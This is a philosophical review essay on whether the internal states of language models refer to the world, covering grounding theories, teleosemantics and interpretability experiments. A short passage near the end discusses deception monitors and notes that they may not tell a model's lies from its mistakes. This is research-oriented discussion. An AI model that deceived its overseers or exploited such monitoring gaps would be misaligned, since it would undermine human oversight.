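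It can also be hard to decide what a state's function is. For example, the designers of the driving system that learned to label pedestrians as red lights wanted the concept to detect red lights, but training rewarded it for detecting either red lights or pedestrians. The concept is wrong whenever it responds to a pedestrian if the designers' intention determines its function, but right if training does, because it then means something like "reason to stop".

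### The octopus and the telegraph

A network trained only on text has never received any input from a tree, so its "tree" feature may track only a pattern in what people write.

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a story that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It knows which signals tend to follow "coconut", but it cannot connect the word with coconuts. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that nobody could work out those intentions from the signals alone.

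They also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version of the story, the islanders might never notice the change. Without the practical prediction, the argument rests on an intuition about meaning, much like the one behind Searle's Chinese room.

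Coelho Mollo and Millière call the puzzle about language models the vector grounding problem, because these models compute with vectors where classical AI used symbols. They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | The word "tree" and actual trees |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and stored perceptions or movements | "Tree" and the look of bark or the movements of climbing |
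| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Tree", "plant" and "branch" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a word | Gardeners agreeing whether "tree" includes tall shrubs |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of knowledge | "Tree" and its entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another, which then needs its own connection to the world. For example, a text might state only that east is the opposite of west and that both are at right angles to north. These relations would still hold if someone swapped "east" and "west", so they can't determine which word refers to which direction.

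Language models pick up some of the world's structure from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which GPT-3 saw a few colour words with their numerical codes and then did well at producing codes for other colours. In another, researchers could use models' representations of city names to estimate the cities' coordinates better than chance. But structural matches are easy to find, just as almost any network can be matched to almost any program if there are no limits on how one is translated into the other. A structural match is therefore evidence that a representation refers to something only if the representation also has the right causes and history.

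Anyone who rejects sensorimotor grounding also rejects Harnad's own solution, in which names get their meaning from copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect "tree" with sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be learning from records of others' lives. The recordings would contain far more information about trees than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a difference of degree.

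Harnad could reply that his sensory copies are more than additional representations because the objects themselves cause them. But then the causal connection is what matters, and text also connects to objects causally, although the connection is longer and passes through people.

### Reference without a body

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal connection to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

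For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to testimony. People see trees and write about them, so the patterns in their writing carry information about trees. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word from others who connect them to it. A language model is connected to the world in the same way, through the people whose writing it learns from.

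The second condition is harder to meet, because training a model to predict text rewards it for predicting common falsehoods. So the main argument concerns fine-tuning with human feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank them by criteria that include truthfulness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If someone asks whether bamboo, which is a grass, is a tree, the ranking should depend on what bamboo is really like. This training preserves internal states that help the model answer correctly because they carry information about plants.

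Raters reward answers they believe are correct, though, so if they all thought bamboo was a tree, training would favour the wrong answer. Developers avoid this when they mark answers by running code or checking proofs, but such training has little bearing on trees. The reward also goes to the whole answer, so it doesn't show that a particular feature survived because it tracked trees. To show that, researchers would have to follow the feature through training and find out which successes depended on it. The argument makes it plausible that some states have functions connected to the world, but it doesn't identify which ones.

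Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. They give the example of a network trained only to predict moves in a board game. Such networks can develop internal states that encode the pieces' positions and affect the predicted move, presumably because tracking the board helps with prediction.

On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't give the model's states new functions. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that newer robot systems train perception and action together. Some states in these systems persist through training because they help the robot act successfully, which makes them better candidates for having meanings connected to the world.

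One reader replied to the post that engineers tune an ordinary automatic controller until it works, so its states were also selected for guiding successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a thermostat's state means something very simple, since they don't claim that meaning requires a mind or that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least allow a model's states to represent things correctly or incorrectly.

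Other critics think the account leaves too much unexplained. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that a historical chain from a word back to an object doesn't explain how a model's internal organization lets the inherited reference guide the model's behaviour. Interpretability research could help explain this because it studies that organization directly.

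### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or prompt a language model and interpret its output. The model's answer is sound if

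P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, including the question. P_AI(h) is the set of claims in the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set of claims that an idealized person could get from reliable texts. If the question is which conifers lose their needles in winter, and the texts list larch, dawn redwood and bald cypress, then "larch" is a sound but incomplete answer, while "larch and spruce" is unsound because the texts don't list spruce. Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination as any claim outside P_human(h), even a true one.

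In their diagram, people also have a direct connection to the world through experience. The model has no such connection, and a human user supplies the meaning of its output. On this view, a language model learns that people write "larches lose their needles" without learning anything about larches, and it uses words that people have grounded but can't ground anything itself.

The formal framework doesn't prove this, because it defines sound answers, and a model could give sound answers whether or not its internal states refer to anything. The diagram assumes the missing connection. The definition also handles new discoveries poorly. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so by that definition a model that produced one before then would have been hallucinating, unless the idealized person can also work out everything that follows from existing texts.

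The philosophical argument is stronger. Floridi and colleagues hold that people ground words through perception and action, and by taking part in a community where they have to give reasons for what they say. They argue that a model's states can refer to things only because people grounded the words first. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's states are connected to the world through people, but they treat how a state got its meaning as a separate question from whether it has meaning now.

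The uranium example shows that a learner can get many meanings from testimony, but someone who has never seen uranium has still seen metals and rocks, just as Harnad's learner who has never seen a zebra has seen horses and stripes. A model trained only on text would have to get all its meanings from testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case.

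Floridi and colleagues' argument is less convincing when they extend it to cameras and robots. They say that a model with a camera still processes digital representations and has no access to the world. But light from a tree causes the pixels in a camera just as it causes signals in the eye, and a brain also has only signals to work with. They answer that people have experiences, whereas robots only process representations. If meaning depends on conscious experience, this is Müller's hard grounding problem again, and tests of a robot's abilities can't settle it. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious whether a much richer connection between a machine's senses and actions could one day be enough.

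They also cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott, which found that models trained on both text and images were sensitive to some pictorial features. But the models differed from people in how they handled an object's orientation and its affordances (the actions it makes possible, such as climbing a branch). These differences suggest that the models had learned less about objects and bodies than people have. That is compatible with both views, because a system can refer to branches and still know little about them.

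### Separate words for scenes and speech

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how networks learn to connect words with scenes. They began with transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening. They gave each word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network had to learn any connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

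The team trained networks from scratch to predict the next token, then gave them new test prompts. In one, a note states that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The network should now give the spoken word "book" a high probability. In the control prompts, the note mentions something else, such as a toy. The measure is how much the matching note helps:

gain = log P(spoken "book" | book in the note) − log P(spoken "book" | toy in the note)

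If the probability is 0.20 with the matching note and 0.02 with the mismatched one, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns, using ten prompts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches.

The gain grew during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, which has a different design. To test whether the networks relied only on how often the two tokens occur near each other, the researchers measured how well that frequency predicted the gain for each noun. It predicted the gain well early in training but less well later, while the gain kept rising. The later increase therefore depended on more than simple co-occurrence, though it could still have come from more complicated statistics of the transcripts.

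LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues attribute this to compression, which makes it hard to look up a particular earlier word. But Mamba-2 also carries a compressed summary forward, so that can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and McCoy's small recurrent networks also recovered all six tokens of a sequence from a single vector. The experiment shows that these LSTMs didn't learn the connection from this training, but they might still be able to represent it.

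#### Heads that fetch the scene

In a 12-layer transformer, the connection depended mainly on attention heads in the middle layers, which Wu and colleagues call aggregate heads. These heads carry information from the word in the note to the position just before the spoken word. The researchers compared switching off these heads with switching off the same number of other heads chosen at random. They measured surprisal, which is −log P for the correct word and is higher when the prediction is worse.

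They then replaced the notes with photographs. A vision network trained only on images, without captions, turned each photograph into a set of vectors, and the language network learned from these vectors and from conversations about the photographs. For mismatches, an image generator painted over the object in question. The gain was smaller than with text but still clear. In this version, a head counted as an aggregate head if a large enough share of its influence from the picture came from the part that showed the object:

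| Experiment | Heads switched off, on average | Surprisal with no change | With random heads off | With aggregate heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | 6.7 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 5.62 |
| Photographs, 70% share | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.11 | 8.96 |
| Photographs, 90% share | 12.7 | 7.69 | 7.87 | 8.40 |

With written notes, removing about seven aggregate heads roughly halved the typical probability of the correct word, while removing random heads made no difference. With photographs, removing random heads also did some damage, but less than removing the aggregate heads. Wu and colleagues also found heads that behave similarly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model for text and images, but they did not run systematic interventions on that model.

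#### Whether this is grounding

The experiment with written notes doesn't test grounding in Harnad's sense. A person watched the scene and wrote "book", so the network connected one symbol with another. Harnad rejected this kind of case in 1993. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments can be seen as studies of symbol binding, like Feng and Steinhardt's work on who lives where.

The photographs are better evidence of grounding. Light from a real book caused the pattern in the picture, and painting over that pattern made the network less likely to predict the word. This resembles the part of Harnad's theory in which a system learns to name what its senses pick up. Floridi and colleagues reply that a picture is still a representation and that the network has only learned a pattern linking two kinds of representation. That objection applies to any system with a camera, so no result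 of this type could answer it.

Teleosemantic theories raise the more specific question of what these heads are for. The network's only task was to predict what people say about pictures. A head that carries information about books might have survived training because it tracks books, or because it tracks whatever makes people say "book". These usually coincide, so researchers could test the head on pictures of objects that people regularly misname to see which one it tracks.

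### How well, and in how much detail

Grounding can be a matter of degree. Anyone who relies on the tree feature may find it more useful to ask what the feature tracks, how accurately and under what conditions. It might correctly indicate whether a tree is present in 98% of photographs taken in daylight and 70% of those taken in fog, and it might also respond to family trees. Researchers can answer these questions empirically without deciding whether the feature "really" refers to trees.

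This approach is limited because a reading can be accurate without matching anything the network uses as a unit. Suppose a network has one feature for leaves and another for things taller than a person. An observer who combined the two could predict very well whether a tree is present, even if the network never combined them.

The network's categories may also differ from ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could produce features that track something real for which people have no concept. The label "tree" would then be an approximation, and the foggy poles might be a clue to what the feature tracks.

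In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede doubts that we have good grounds for such detailed labels in general. He accepts that a network as a whole represents something, because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world. But models differ in how much of their internal structure we can interpret this way. In a simple statistical model of house prices, nearly every term corresponds to something about a house. Some models of fluids move imaginary particles around a grid. They predict large-scale flow well, but anyone who took the grid as a description of real water would be badly misled. Duede thinks trained networks are more like the fluid models.

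Duede examines several reasons for thinking otherwise. One is that networks have layers, as the visual cortex does, but the cortex also sends a lot of information backwards, and real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones. Another comes from heat maps, which show the parts of a picture that affect a network's answer. A map that highlights an eagle's beak and white head may suggest that the network has concepts of beaks and heads, but networks often rely on cues that people would not expect, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs. A third reason is that each layer builds on the one before, but Duede answers that combining functions isn't the same as combining meanings.

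Duede gives the example of a network that predicts a property of materials from the elements they contain. Its designers found that an early layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede thinks this conclusion assumes what it is supposed to prove, because the designers interpreted the groups using chemistry they already knew.

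Duede wrote this in March 2023, and some of the evidence he wanted now exists. When Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal character count, the model started new lines in different places. This is much better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing a specific internal quantity. But it covers one skill in a large model, so it doesn't justify assuming every feature has such a clear interpretation.

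His distinction between explaining a network and learning about the world still holds. An intervention on the materials network could show that the network relies on a certain grouping of elements. Chemists would need evidence from the materials themselves to show that the grouping reflects something real about them.

### What interpretability needs from a theory of meaning

Much of interpretability research can do without a theory of meaning. The trained network and its accidental copy with the same weights would give the same results in every test, so a finding based only on those tests can't depend on which theory of meaning is right. Other claims about the tree feature require more:

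| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The feature is usually active when there is a tree | Correlation in varied examples |
| The network uses the feature to count trees | Interventions that change the count |
| The feature was wrong about the pole in fog | A standard of correctness, from the feature's function or from people's purposes |
| The model believes there is a tree | A theory of belief, as well as evidence about the model's internal states |
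| The feature reveals something new about trees | Independent evidence from trees |

Explaining the network that adds by rotating points requires only the kinds of evidence in the first two rows. The same is true of a monitor for harmful text, which works if the chosen neurons reliably separate harmful text from harmless text, regardless of what those neurons represent in the network.

Claims about deception assume more about a network's internal states. A model that lies represents one thing as true and states another, so it must have states that can be true or false. A monitor could still learn to recognize a pattern that precedes false answers without anyone settling whether the model has such states. But the pattern might be absent when the model is mistaken, so engineers would need to know whether the monitor detects lies, mistakes or both.

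The idea of function can also help researchers make predictions, even if they doubt that it explains meaning. If the training pictures contained no fog, nothing in training would have penalized the feature for responding to a pole in fog. Researchers who know this can test the network on foggy pictures before anyone relies on it.
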